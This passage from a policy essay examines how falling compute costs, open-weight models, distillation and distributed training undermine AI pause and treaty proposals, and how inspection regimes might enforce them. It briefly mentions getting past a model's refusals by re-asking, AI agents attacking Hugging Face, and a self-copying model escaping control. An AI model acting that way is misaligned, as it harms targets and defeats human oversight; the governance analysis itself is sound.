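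If many of the discoveries work at small scale or consist of better training data, the ceiling on training runs would do much less to slow the fall in computing needed to build dangerous AI. If a pause stopped only large runs and let companies use AI for everything else, the computing needed might then fall faster than it does now. This is a strong reason for a pause to cover AI research by AI systems, whether its purpose is to buy time for safety research or to keep dangerous AI hard to build.

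### Methods that need very little compute

All these rates describe gradual improvement in one kind of AI, the language model. Byrnes expects a different kind to replace it, one that learns without huge collections of human text and needs very little compute to get from a blank start to human-level intelligence. He summed up the worry in the subtitle of an earlier essay, "Brain in a box in a basement". If he is right, the computing needed to build dangerous AI would drop suddenly when somebody found the method, rather than gradually over several years.

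The human brain is the usual evidence that this is possible. It runs on roughly 20 watts, so it uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first twenty years. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost $280. The training run of $10^{26}$ operations described earlier would use about 30,000 times as much energy.

That comparison shows that intelligence can develop on little energy, but not that it can do so on present chips. Neurons work very differently from transistors, and nobody knows how many chip operations would match their work. Part of the brain's efficiency could come from its hardware, which better software cannot copy. Evolution also shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years before any child began to learn, which might count as a very long training run. But the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, far too little to store anything like the weights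 of a large model. It may contain an excellent learning method and some useful instincts, but most of what an adult knows has to come from experience.

The history of language models offers only weak guidance. Byrnes thinks it suggests that researchers quickly find most of the efficiency available within one approach, so the next approach could also mature fast, though he concedes that this is not strong evidence. But the Transformer, the most valuable idea in that history, showed its full advantage only in large training runs. If the next big idea behaves similarly, its inventors will need a lot of compute to discover how good it is.

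Nobody can usefully predict when, or whether, someone will invent a method that needs little compute, so such a method doesn't fit into a formula with yearly rates. The possibility still limits what a compute threshold can prevent, since a threshold set for language models would completely miss a system built this way. Strict caps might even speed up the invention because, as Barnett notes, researchers who can't get much compute have more reason to look for methods that don't need it.

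## How soon frontier abilities reach smaller developers

Estimates of how fast software lowers the computing needed vary widely, so it helps to look at how long other developers have taken to match the best models. This is easiest to track for developers who publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. The leading American models are closed, meaning their developers keep the weights private and sell access over the internet.

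### The delay before open models catch up

Epoch AI measures the delay between closed and open models with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The time since that date averaged four months, compared with three between January 2023 and October 2025. Because scores on the index are uncertain, the researchers counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of simulated repeats of the scoring, which favors open models. When they required the open model to have the higher central estimate, the delay grew to six months.

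Newer figures are similar. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days between each major open model's release and that of the first public closed model to score at least as high on a different combined index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December. These delays are measured at launch. They grow afterwards because the open model stays the same while the frontier advances, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was already 93 days behind by 3 December.

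Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, compared models by METR's time horizons instead of test scores and found that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure agrees with Epoch AI's. It also found that time horizons double every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months. That seems unlikely as long as open developers learn much of what they know from closed ones.

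### Where test scores flatter the followers

Developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks, and those who publish open models seem to do this more. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests. One online comparison found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open models and the frontier by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may come from how models are hosted, because testers who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese models through outside companies, whose versions may work less well.

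A model can also score well without being useful for real work. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind the frontier at its release in January 2025, by Raschka's measure, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They consider Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, capable of many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at launch, only about a month less than R1, so a small drop in the delay came with a large gain in usefulness.

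The delay also varies between abilities. Among the dangerous ones, cyberattack has the best measurements. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The institute gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February. The institute also ran longer tests in simulated company networks. One requires 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on that test as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

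The overall delay of four to seven months is shorter than the six to ten months that AISI measured through most of 2025. AISI treats the network tests as weaker evidence because it has only a few and the networks have no defenders. It also warns that the result does not predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that improved unusually sharply on earlier ones.

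Later tests suggest that cyber skills do take longer to spread than general ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied an index made only of cyber tests to GLM-5.3. British and American government testers also found Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks, The Decoder reports, although it looked only three months behind on the general index. Outside cyber, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a delay of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

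Almost all these comparisons measure the delay from a closed model's public release. The developer may already have had the model for months, so the delay from when someone first built a model with that ability is longer than the published figures.

### Running a model on a gaming card

An open model may still need equipment that few people own. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends running it on 64 or more AI chips. Tom's Hardware reports that in Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on a single GPU scored 23 points below.

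In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long frontier performance takes to reach Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost under $2,500. The card has 32 gigabytes of memory, which must be enough for

$$\text{weights} + \text{cache} + \text{overhead}$$

where the cache holds the model's intermediate results for the text it is working on. If each weight takes up about 4 bits, a model with 40 billion parameters fits. The best models of that size matched earlier frontier scores after 7.4 and 7.3 months on two exam-style benchmarks and after 6.3 months on a combined index. On LM Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences, the delay was 12.4 months. The longer delay with human judges suggests that small models are better at exams than at other work, and Epoch AI itself warns that their developers are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks.

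The limit of 40 billion parameters is based on a model that handles about 8,000 tokens at a time. Some reasoning models now average 20,000 tokens per answer. At that length, the cache takes up more than twice as much memory, which leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters.

These figures mostly describe how well models answer questions, and the ability to do long tasks with many steps may take longer to reach home computers. In a talk that AI Engineer summarises, Ahmad Osman predicted that a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027, and he called this conservative. GLM-5.2 roughly matched the closed frontier of February 2026 on short cyber tasks, so such a model would be nearly two years behind the frontier. This is one speaker's forecast, but a two-year delay would be far shorter than the thirty years or more that Yudkowsky wanted a barrier to last.

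### Why studies of falling prices disagree

Most people who use AI pay for it by the token, so they notice falling prices sooner than falling hardware requirements. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the price of a token at a given level of performance falls 50-fold a year, though prices have fallen much faster for some tasks than for others. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a rate of 5-fold to 10-fold a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

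Epoch AI's figure is the price per token, while *The Price of Progress* measures the cost of running a whole benchmark. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and Epoch AI found that the average output of reasoning models grows 5-fold a year, so the cost of an answer falls by less than the price of a token. If a token costs one fiftieth as much but a job takes five times as many tokens, the job costs one tenth as much, which matches the upper end of the estimate in *The Price of Progress*. The match is only rough, because output may grow more slowly among models of equal ability than it does on average.

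Mozilla found that the price of using a model about as good as GPT-4 fell from $20 per million tokens to $0.40 in the three years to 2026, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. This 50-fold fall is easy to confuse with Epoch AI's, but it took three years, so the yearly fall was about 3.7-fold. Mozilla's figure covers only one old level of ability, and the price may fall more slowly once even very small models can reach that level.

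Competition also lowers prices. Any cloud company can sell access to an open model, so sellers can't keep large margins. In July 2026, DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for one of its models while an outside company offered the same model for $0.18, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. The same article gives average costs per task of $0.04 for DeepSeek's best model, $0.95 for Kimi K3 and $2.75 for Anthropic's Fable. The models are not equally good, so the cost differences don't measure efficiency alone.

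Staying at the frontier costs more every year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic's spending grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. These totals include research and serving customers as well as training, so they don't show the cost of a single training run.

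### How followers save time and compute

Followers can reach similar scores with much less computing than the leaders. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the Capabilities Index in January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150, and the difference is within the uncertainty of the scores. Kimi K2.5 took about $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, roughly one eleventh of the estimate for GPT-5, although Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 figure speculative.

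ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, compares developers who trail the leader to a cyclist who rides close behind another and faces less wind. A developer a few months behind can read about methods that already work and skip the experiments that failed. It can hire people who know the leader's methods, or steal the methods. It can also wait for the price of training material to drop. Frontier laboratories pay a premium for new datasets and for practice environments, in which a model attempts tasks and software marks the results. Suppliers often sell the same material to others months later for much less.

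Distillation has received the most attention. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had found 16 million exchanges in which Chinese companies collected training material from Claude. About 13 million came from MiniMax, which focused on programming tasks. In September, Anthropic described an Alibaba campaign of 151 million exchanges.

American companies now hide most of their models' reasoning and try to detect customers who are copying the models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the amount of data that copiers obtain by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Resellers already give Chinese users access to Claude through servers abroad, and some sell the resulting conversations as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short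 summary.

Hiding a model's reasoning is least effective at preventing others from copying its programming ability. The customer's own computer usually edits the files and runs the tests, so the customer sees every action the model takes. A follower can train on those actions and use the tests to check the results. Programming is also the skill a model most needs for AI research and cyberattacks, so the easiest ability to copy is one of the most important for a pause to contain.

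Some followers are good at building models. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* points out that Z.ai was founded in 2019 and has developed its GLM models since 2021, longer than almost anyone else in the industry has worked on one line of models. ChinaTalk doubts that greater skill explains much of the followers' speed, because laboratories with more chips can run more experiments and should find more improvements. But chips alone aren't enough, since Amazon's best open model was further behind than Moonshot's even though Amazon has far more chips.

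### When the leader stops

If followers depend on the leader, a pause by the leader should slow them too. In December 2026, ChinaTalk tried to estimate by how much. It starts from Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. It then uses an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones. Based on how abilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should put the American laboratories about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates, partly from experiments with DeepSeek's R1, that distillation lets Chinese laboratories recover 6.5 of those months. ChinaTalk concludes that Chinese laboratories would be 13 to 14 months behind if they had nobody to follow.

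The 13-month estimate is plausible. If training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods make it three times as effective each year, effective compute at the frontier grows 16-fold in a little over twelve months. The share due to distillation is much less certain because it rests on few experiments. The ChinaTalk article suggests that learning from the leader in other ways adds more than IFP counts. It also suggests adding two months to the American lead to account for models that companies have built but not released.

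These numbers give a rough estimate of what would happen if American companies stopped completely and Chinese ones continued. Chinese developers might catch up after about seven months by learning from existing models. To go further, they would have to rely on their own research, which would take 13 or 14 months from the start of the pause to reach the same level. An American pause could therefore last a year, longer than the seven-month gap suggests, without a Chinese model getting clearly ahead, but almost no American lead would remain at the end.

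The calculation assumes that Chinese companies don't gain access to many more chips during the pause, which depends partly on export controls. It also assumes that their own research continues at its current pace. If they had an AI system that could do most AI research by itself, they would no longer need to learn from an American company's advances.

The leader would lose less of its lead in a partial slowdown. On IFP's scale, a 16-fold advantage in compute amounts to a 13-month lead, so a twofold advantage amounts to a little over three months. An American company that gave up half its compute would lose about three months of its lead.

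ChinaTalk also considers a rule under which American companies keep building models but test them for longer before releasing them. If the rule delayed releases by six months, and learning from American models saves Chinese developers about six months, the gap might hardly change, because Chinese developers would also wait six months longer for new models to copy. The rule could give defenders more time before dangerous abilities spread, but it would not give researchers more time before those abilities exist. The companies would also have powerful unreleased models that someone could steal.

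### Training over the internet

A small developer without a large data centre might combine many small ones. Barnett regards this as one of the main ways to get around a law that monitors only large clusters. It is difficult because chips ordinarily exchange results after every training step, over very fast connections. Sending a terabyte over a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection takes more than two hours, so chips that had to do this at every step would spend nearly all their time waiting. Developers can reduce the problem by letting each site train alone for many steps before exchanging compressed changes to the model.

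Small groups have trained working language models like this, but a frontier model would need so many sites that the project would be hard to hide. The run of $10^{26}$ operations described earlier needs 29,000 H100s for 100 days. With eight H100s at each site, the organisers would need about 3,600 sites, even if no chip ever waited for data.

If algorithmic progress cuts the computing needed for a given capability threefold a year, distributed training would need about 130 sites to reach it after three years and 15 after five. Distributed training and algorithmic progress together therefore weaken a compute threshold much more than either does alone. Barnett suggests limiting how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, although skilled operators might disguise it.

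### After a dangerous model's release

Once a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights, anyone else can download them instead of paying for the chips, electricity and failed experiments that went into training the model. They can also train it further for a small fraction of the original cost. Renting 64 H100s, the number Mozilla lists for Kimi K3, costs about $175 an hour at October's price, while the chips to train a frontier model cost about $190 million.

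Current open models give an idea of what users could then do for little money. In AISI's simulated company network, an attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each.

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user who has the weights can often undo that training easily. Users often don't even need to do this. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times. A company that runs a closed model can also watch for misuse, ban customers, repair weak safeguards and, in the worst case, withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options once the weights are public.

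To control how the copies are used, a government would have to monitor every cluster that could run them, including small ones. This would become harder as developers fitted the same abilities into smaller models. Barnett notes that if the released model could do AI research, people could use it to find better training methods without doing a large training run themselves.

Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. In the same article, Papadatos calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week while a hospital can't. Safety researchers also need access to weights for some experiments.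 These are good reasons to publish many models, but a release can't be undone, so someone has to judge the danger beforehand. The White House's voluntary reviews for cyber risk reportedly cover certain closed models and no open ones.

The timing of a pause matters. If a pause starts after someone has trained a dangerous model, and it doesn't cover developers of open models, the delays measured for cyber skills suggest that a comparable model could be public within four to seven months.

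## Proposals to keep dangerous training hard

Nobody can take back a model once it is published, so people who want to keep dangerous AI hard to build try to stop it from being trained. Their proposals rely on frontier training needing thousands of specialised chips, and all of the proposals become harder to enforce as better methods reduce that number.

### A ceiling on training runs

The most detailed draft treaty is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), which proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban any training run above $10^{24}$ operations. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit is about a hundredth of the operations in a typical frontier run. Training DeepSeek-R1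 took roughly $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations, so repeating it would be illegal under the treaty.

The limit is low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. Three other proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) would allow far more. One sets its strict limit at $10^{25}$ operations. The other two set theirs at $10^{27}$, which would allow runs ten times larger than a typical frontier run.

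Under the MIRI draft, anyone with more than 16 H100s or the equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored data centre. Inspectors would check whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. Governments would track every new chip from the factory and search for chips already sold. People could still use existing models.

At 40 percent of peak speed, 16 H100s would take five years to carry out $10^{24}$ operations, so today the rule leaves a comfortable margin. But Scher and colleagues accept the estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, and the largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink at the same rate. After three years, the 16-chip limit would fall below one chip. Governments would then have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps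 impossible.

### Limits on research

To avoid this, the treaty would also restrict research that makes general AI more capable or makes violations harder to detect. The authors call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but think both steady progress and sudden jumps make them necessary. They credit the Transformer alone with a sevenfold reduction in compute, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another jump like that, or an approach that doesn't use deep learning, could make the thresholds useless with little warning.

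They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Developers would be allowed to use only approved methods in monitored training runs, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

This check works only on chips that inspectors know about. As *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out, one secret data centre could develop a method and another could use it. AI systems that can do research are a harder problem because running one takes few chips. Inspectors could be confident that nobody was using one for AI research only if they monitored virtually every cluster. The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, which is safe only as long as no model that fits on such a cluster can do much AI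 research.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a more intrusive method, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside AI companies with read-only access to staff communications, work logs, code and records of chip use. The inspectors could probably enforce detailed rules, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves, but they would not have this access to a secret laboratory.

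Critics have called even chip tracking a step towards a global surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the United States already regulates drugs such as Xanax in much the same way. Factories and pharmacies register, submit to inspections and record their sales, and few people consider this tyranny. The comparison works well for AI chips, which are expensive and belong mostly to large companies, but it is less reassuring about interviewing scientists or reading employees' messages. Secrecy rules for nuclear weapons research are a closer precedent for those measures, although AI research has many more civilian uses.

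Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse these powers, but they answer that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, a far greater concentration of power. That is a strong answer for someone who expects superintelligence soon and thinks its owners could control it. The treaty's powers are the more immediate danger for anyone who thinks superintelligence is decades away.

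### Losses that governments could not reverse

Barnett, who is also an author of the MIRI draft, examines how governments could lose the ability to impose such a treaty. He rates how hard it would be to recover from each kind of loss:

| Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| States refuse inspections | Governments lose track of existing chips | Better methods cut the compute needed |
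| AI companies gain political influence | Chip production spreads to more places | A new kind of AI needs far less compute |
| Developers learn to deceive chip monitors | Training across many small sites becomes practical | Somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model |
| Nobody is willing to punish violations | Restrictions on research fail | Its weights leak or its developer publishes them |
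| | Society comes to depend on AI | A model that can copy itself and acquire computers escapes |
| | More countries become important in AI | |

Most of the reversible losses are political, and the worst ones involve knowledge or software that people can copy. This is a reason to restrict research early, but inspectors would find the research restrictions the hardest part of the treaty to verify.

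The ratings are Barnett's judgement, and some could turn out differently. He classes deceptive developers as a reversible problem because inspectors can always switch the chips off as a last resort. But that would also stop people from using existing models, so governments could reverse the problem only at great economic cost.

### Chips that can run models but not train them

Under the MIRI treaty, the world would keep its training chips and monitor how people use them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country could break the treaty openly and use its chips to advance quickly, before others could stop it. If governments dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, rebuilding might take a decade or more.

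In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause", which falls between these two options. Two of them, Berkeley statistician William Fithian and Berkeley philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained it to Nautilus. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. These would omit or restrict operations that training requires, so even a very large number of them would be of little practical use for training. Some could have one approved model's weights built into their circuits. Such chips already exist, but they become obsolete whenever a better model comes out, so a pause would make them a better investment. As production of the new chips grew, governments would retire the old training chips.

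The plan relies on the small number of companies that make essential equipment. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on one German company, Zeiss, for the machines' mirrors. Copying this supply chain would probably take even an advanced country more than a decade, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an article on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An earlier essay, *We need a hardware moratorium now*, also argued for targeting chip factories because they are much harder to hide than data centres.

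Inspectors would need to check that factories didn't secretly return to making training chips, and to monitor the old chips for years while new ones replaced them. Fithian thinks they could find most of the old chips through sales and tax records, since a business that hides $10 million of computer equipment gives up a large tax deduction. A government that wanted to hide its own chips wouldn't have that incentive to report them.

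Holliday said the pause would last "maybe 10 years" if both the United States and China take part. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a Mint article by three people who co-wrote the report, says a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Fithian estimates that GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. Someone trying to go well beyond Astra would need to divert even more chips while pretending to use them for something else.

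Training costs fall because chips and training methods improve, and a hardwired pause would remove only the first cause. A violator would have only old chips, some of which would fail each year. But researchers would keep finding better methods, often with only a few GPUs, and AI systems running on inference-only chips could help them.

The proposal could also create monopolies. If nobody may train a new frontier model, the companies that own the approved ones face no new competitors. The Mint article acknowledges this and calls for regulation to limit those companies' market power. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues reject any new regulatory system likely to concentrate power in a few companies, and they doubt whether the benefits of slowing AI outweigh the harms. Price controls or compulsory licensing might help, but a chip with one company's model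 built into it would leave customers with little choice.

Safety research would also suffer if researchers could no longer train and alter models. The AI Futures Project suggests a similar rule in *How to pace the US frontier*, but only as a stopgap. Under that rule, companies would use all their compute to serve outside customers. For a ten-year pause, the Mint article suggests internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training chips for work they declare openly. How much the pause helped safety research would depend on how large and open these preserves were.

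### Where enforcement breaks down

Koopmanschap and Barten ask which part of an agreement fails first as dangerous training needs fewer chips. Inspectors can always switch off chips in monitored data centres, and new chips come from a few factories that governments can watch or close. But finding hidden chips gets much harder as the sites get smaller.

They put the limit at about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site that size draws around 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is visible in satellite images. One classifier for such images detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. The smaller a site is, the more it looks like an ordinary commercial building, and many other customers use as much electricity.

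The figure rests on that one open study, so it could be too pessimistic. Intelligence agencies may do better, and an employee may report a site that no satellite would identify. It could also be too optimistic, because it assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. The authors can't rule out that sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents would stay hidden if someone tried hard to conceal them.

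Sales records provide another check. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the others, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. If governments track all new production, inspectors need to find these chips only once, at the start of the agreement.

The smallest site that satellites reliably detect is over 600 times larger than the MIRI limit of 16 chips. A hidden site of 10,000 H100s could carry out $10^{24}$ operations in three days and $10^{26}$ in under ten months. Inspectors who relied on satellites could therefore miss a run as large as a typical frontier run today. To find such sites, they would need sales records, informants and cooperation from the country they were inspecting.

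The same figure gives a rough test of the ten-year claim. Suppose that a dangerous model needs at least as many chips as Astra took, and that enforcement fails once a violator can train it on 10,000 H100-equivalents in the same time. The result depends on how fast software reduces the number of chips needed:

| Yearly software factor | Years until 10,000 chips can do the work of 100,000 | Years until 10,000 chips can do the work of 1,000,000 |
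|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 1.9 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| 1.5 | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| 1.25 | 10.3 | 20.6 |

If software progress continues at the usual estimate of a factor of 3 a year, a hardwired pause would stay enforceable for two to four years. For the pause to last ten years, progress would have to slow to a factor of 1.26 a year if a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips, or 1.58 if it takes a million. The rough estimate for research with frozen budgets was about 1.5, so ten years is plausible in the million-chip case and optimistic in the 100,000-chip case. A violator willing to train for a year instead of five months would shorten all these times. Better detection, or having few chips left to hide, would lengthen them.

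### A minimum distance from danger

A September 2026 essay, *AI breakout time*, proposes directly regulating how long it would take someone to get from a permitted model to a dangerous one, which a ceiling on training runs doesn't specify. The idea comes from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having a bomb. The essay defines dangerous AI as a system that can improve itself without human help or can help someone carry out a biological attack. Its goal is for even a skilled and well-funded team to need two to three years to build one from a permitted model.

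The author thinks a year should be enough for slow human institutions to respond, but estimates of AI progress are so uncertain that a supposed three years might turn out to be one. Progress also speeds up because better models help build their successors. A model that is 80 percent of the way to being dangerous may therefore be harmless itself but still leave inspectors too little time.

Regulators could lengthen the breakout time by permitting weaker models or fewer chips. The essay suggests that allowing GPT-6 might be about as safe as allowing an older Claude model and twice as many chips. If someone leaked a better training method, regulators would tighten one of these limits. Adjusting the limits this way deals with falling costs more directly than a fixed threshold does, as long as regulators hear about the new method.

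The proposal would probably require giving up models that people already use. Its author thinks full self-improvement is one to two years away and would destroy the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's strongest models. But rival governments couldn't verify the deletion, and open models limit how much progress it could undo. The author estimates that open models are six to eight months behind the leading ones, so at the current pace, reaching full self-improvement from an open model would take between one and a half years and a little over two and a half. Strict limits on chips would have to provide the rest of the safety margin.

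Iran's uranium was also much easier to measure than AI progress. An inspector can weigh uranium and calculate how much more work a bomb requires, but nobody can reliably calculate how many months it would take to get from a given AI model to a catastrophic one. Regulators could time experts as they attempt the next step under supervision, but the experiment might create what the agreement forbids.

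The Iran deal collapsed. The essay blames politics rather than the deal's design, but an AI agreement would have to survive politics too. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* objects more broadly that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it credits American protection of allies, more than the treaty, with keeping the number so low. If one superintelligence could threaten everyone, even a single failure would be too many. The objection is weaker against a plan that only tries to gain time, since an agreement that is broken late would still have provided years for safety research.

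### How long rivals would keep to an agreement

Even a violation that inspectors can detect may pay off if they detect it too late. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that agree to stop capability research while safety research continues. One is six months ahead. The follower makes progress through its own research and by learning from the leader, which closes a fixed share of the gap each month. If the follower's own research had a constant speed $a$, it would catch up with a leader that stopped in

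$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

months, where $G$ is the gap in capability and $\delta$ is the monthly share that learning closes, about 10.6 percent. The follower has less to learn as it gets closer, so catching up takes 12 months and not six. ChinaTalk's estimates for Chinese developers are of similar size.

During the pause, both countries' compute keeps doubling every six months. The gap stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating later has more chips to use. It needs 12 months to catch up if it starts cheating when the pause begins, 8.6 months if it starts after one year, and 5.7 months if it starts after two.

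Gan gives each outcome a value for each country. Cooperation is worth 2.5 before the cost of monitoring and an open race is worth 1. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2. If its rival discovers the cheating in time, the rival restarts its own research and both end up in the race. Suppose that inspectors discover cheating at an average rate of $m$ times a month and have $w$ months to do so. Cheating then doesn't pay if

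$$m \geq \frac{1}{w}\ln\left(\frac{3.2 - 1}{2.5 - 1}\right) \approx \frac{0.383}{w}$$

A shorter catch-up time therefore requires more monitoring. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by $27m$, and neither will accept a loss larger than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so the catch-up time must be at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that after 18.9 months, and from then on each country would lose more from the monitoring required than it gains from cooperating.

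| Version of the example | Last month in which cooperation works |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| Restarting takes a month after cheating comes to light | 14.8 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader and doesn't learn from it | never |

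Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation less risky and so more valuable. Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause suggests that it cuts the risk of catastrophe under cooperation by 32 percent, which would lower the example's assumed risk from 10 percent to 6.8 percent. With monitoring at half the cost, the length of the planned pause determines the date of 31.8 months, because after that a cheater could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

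Most of the inputs are assumptions. The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Gan derives the follower's reliance on learning from them. Without evidence to guide the choices, Gan set the values of survival and strategic control, the cost of monitoring, and the 12 months allowed for detecting cheating by the leader. The months in the table are therefore illustrations, not forecasts. The mechanism, that growing compute leaves less time to respond, depends much less on these numbers.

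Gan also reruns the game with the AI Futures Project's 75 percent risk of catastrophe at full speed. An open race is then so dangerous that at first the leader would not restart even if it caught the follower cheating. Its threat to restart becomes credible only after safety research has made a race less deadly, and cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. With a 25 percent risk, the leader would restart, but cooperation fails almost at once because a race is not bad enough to justify giving up much to avoid it.

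A deal could satisfy both governments and still not reliably prevent a dangerous model. The monitoring in the example makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring, over three times what the countries would pay for.

On the other hand, Gan assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In the simulation, a leader that waits the full 36 months still finishes first, because the follower's own research is so slow. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would have little reason to cheat.

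The catch-up time shrinks because compute keeps growing, and a halt to chip production would remove that cause. A rough calculation with Gan's equations gives a constant catch-up time of about 15 months if nobody's compute grows. Retiring training chips could lengthen it further. Better methods would still shorten it, but the calculation suggests that chip controls would help an agreement last as well as keep training expensive.

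### Plan A's five-year pause

The AI Futures Project's Plan A calls for a longer pause than any in Gan's table. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, halt frontier development in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Both sides declare their compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers may train models only in audited clusters. According to Astral Codex Ten, the chips would eventually carry cryptographic software that lets either government stop them at any time.

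If compute kept doubling every six months for all five years, then under Gan's equations the follower would need only about one month to catch up near the end. For cooperation to last all five years, monitoring would have to cost roughly a sixth of what Gan assumes. Plan A might achieve this, since its inspectors would have practiced for six years before the pause began and its controls would cover the hardware itself. A remote switch could also stop a violator's known chips immediately, though not hidden ones.

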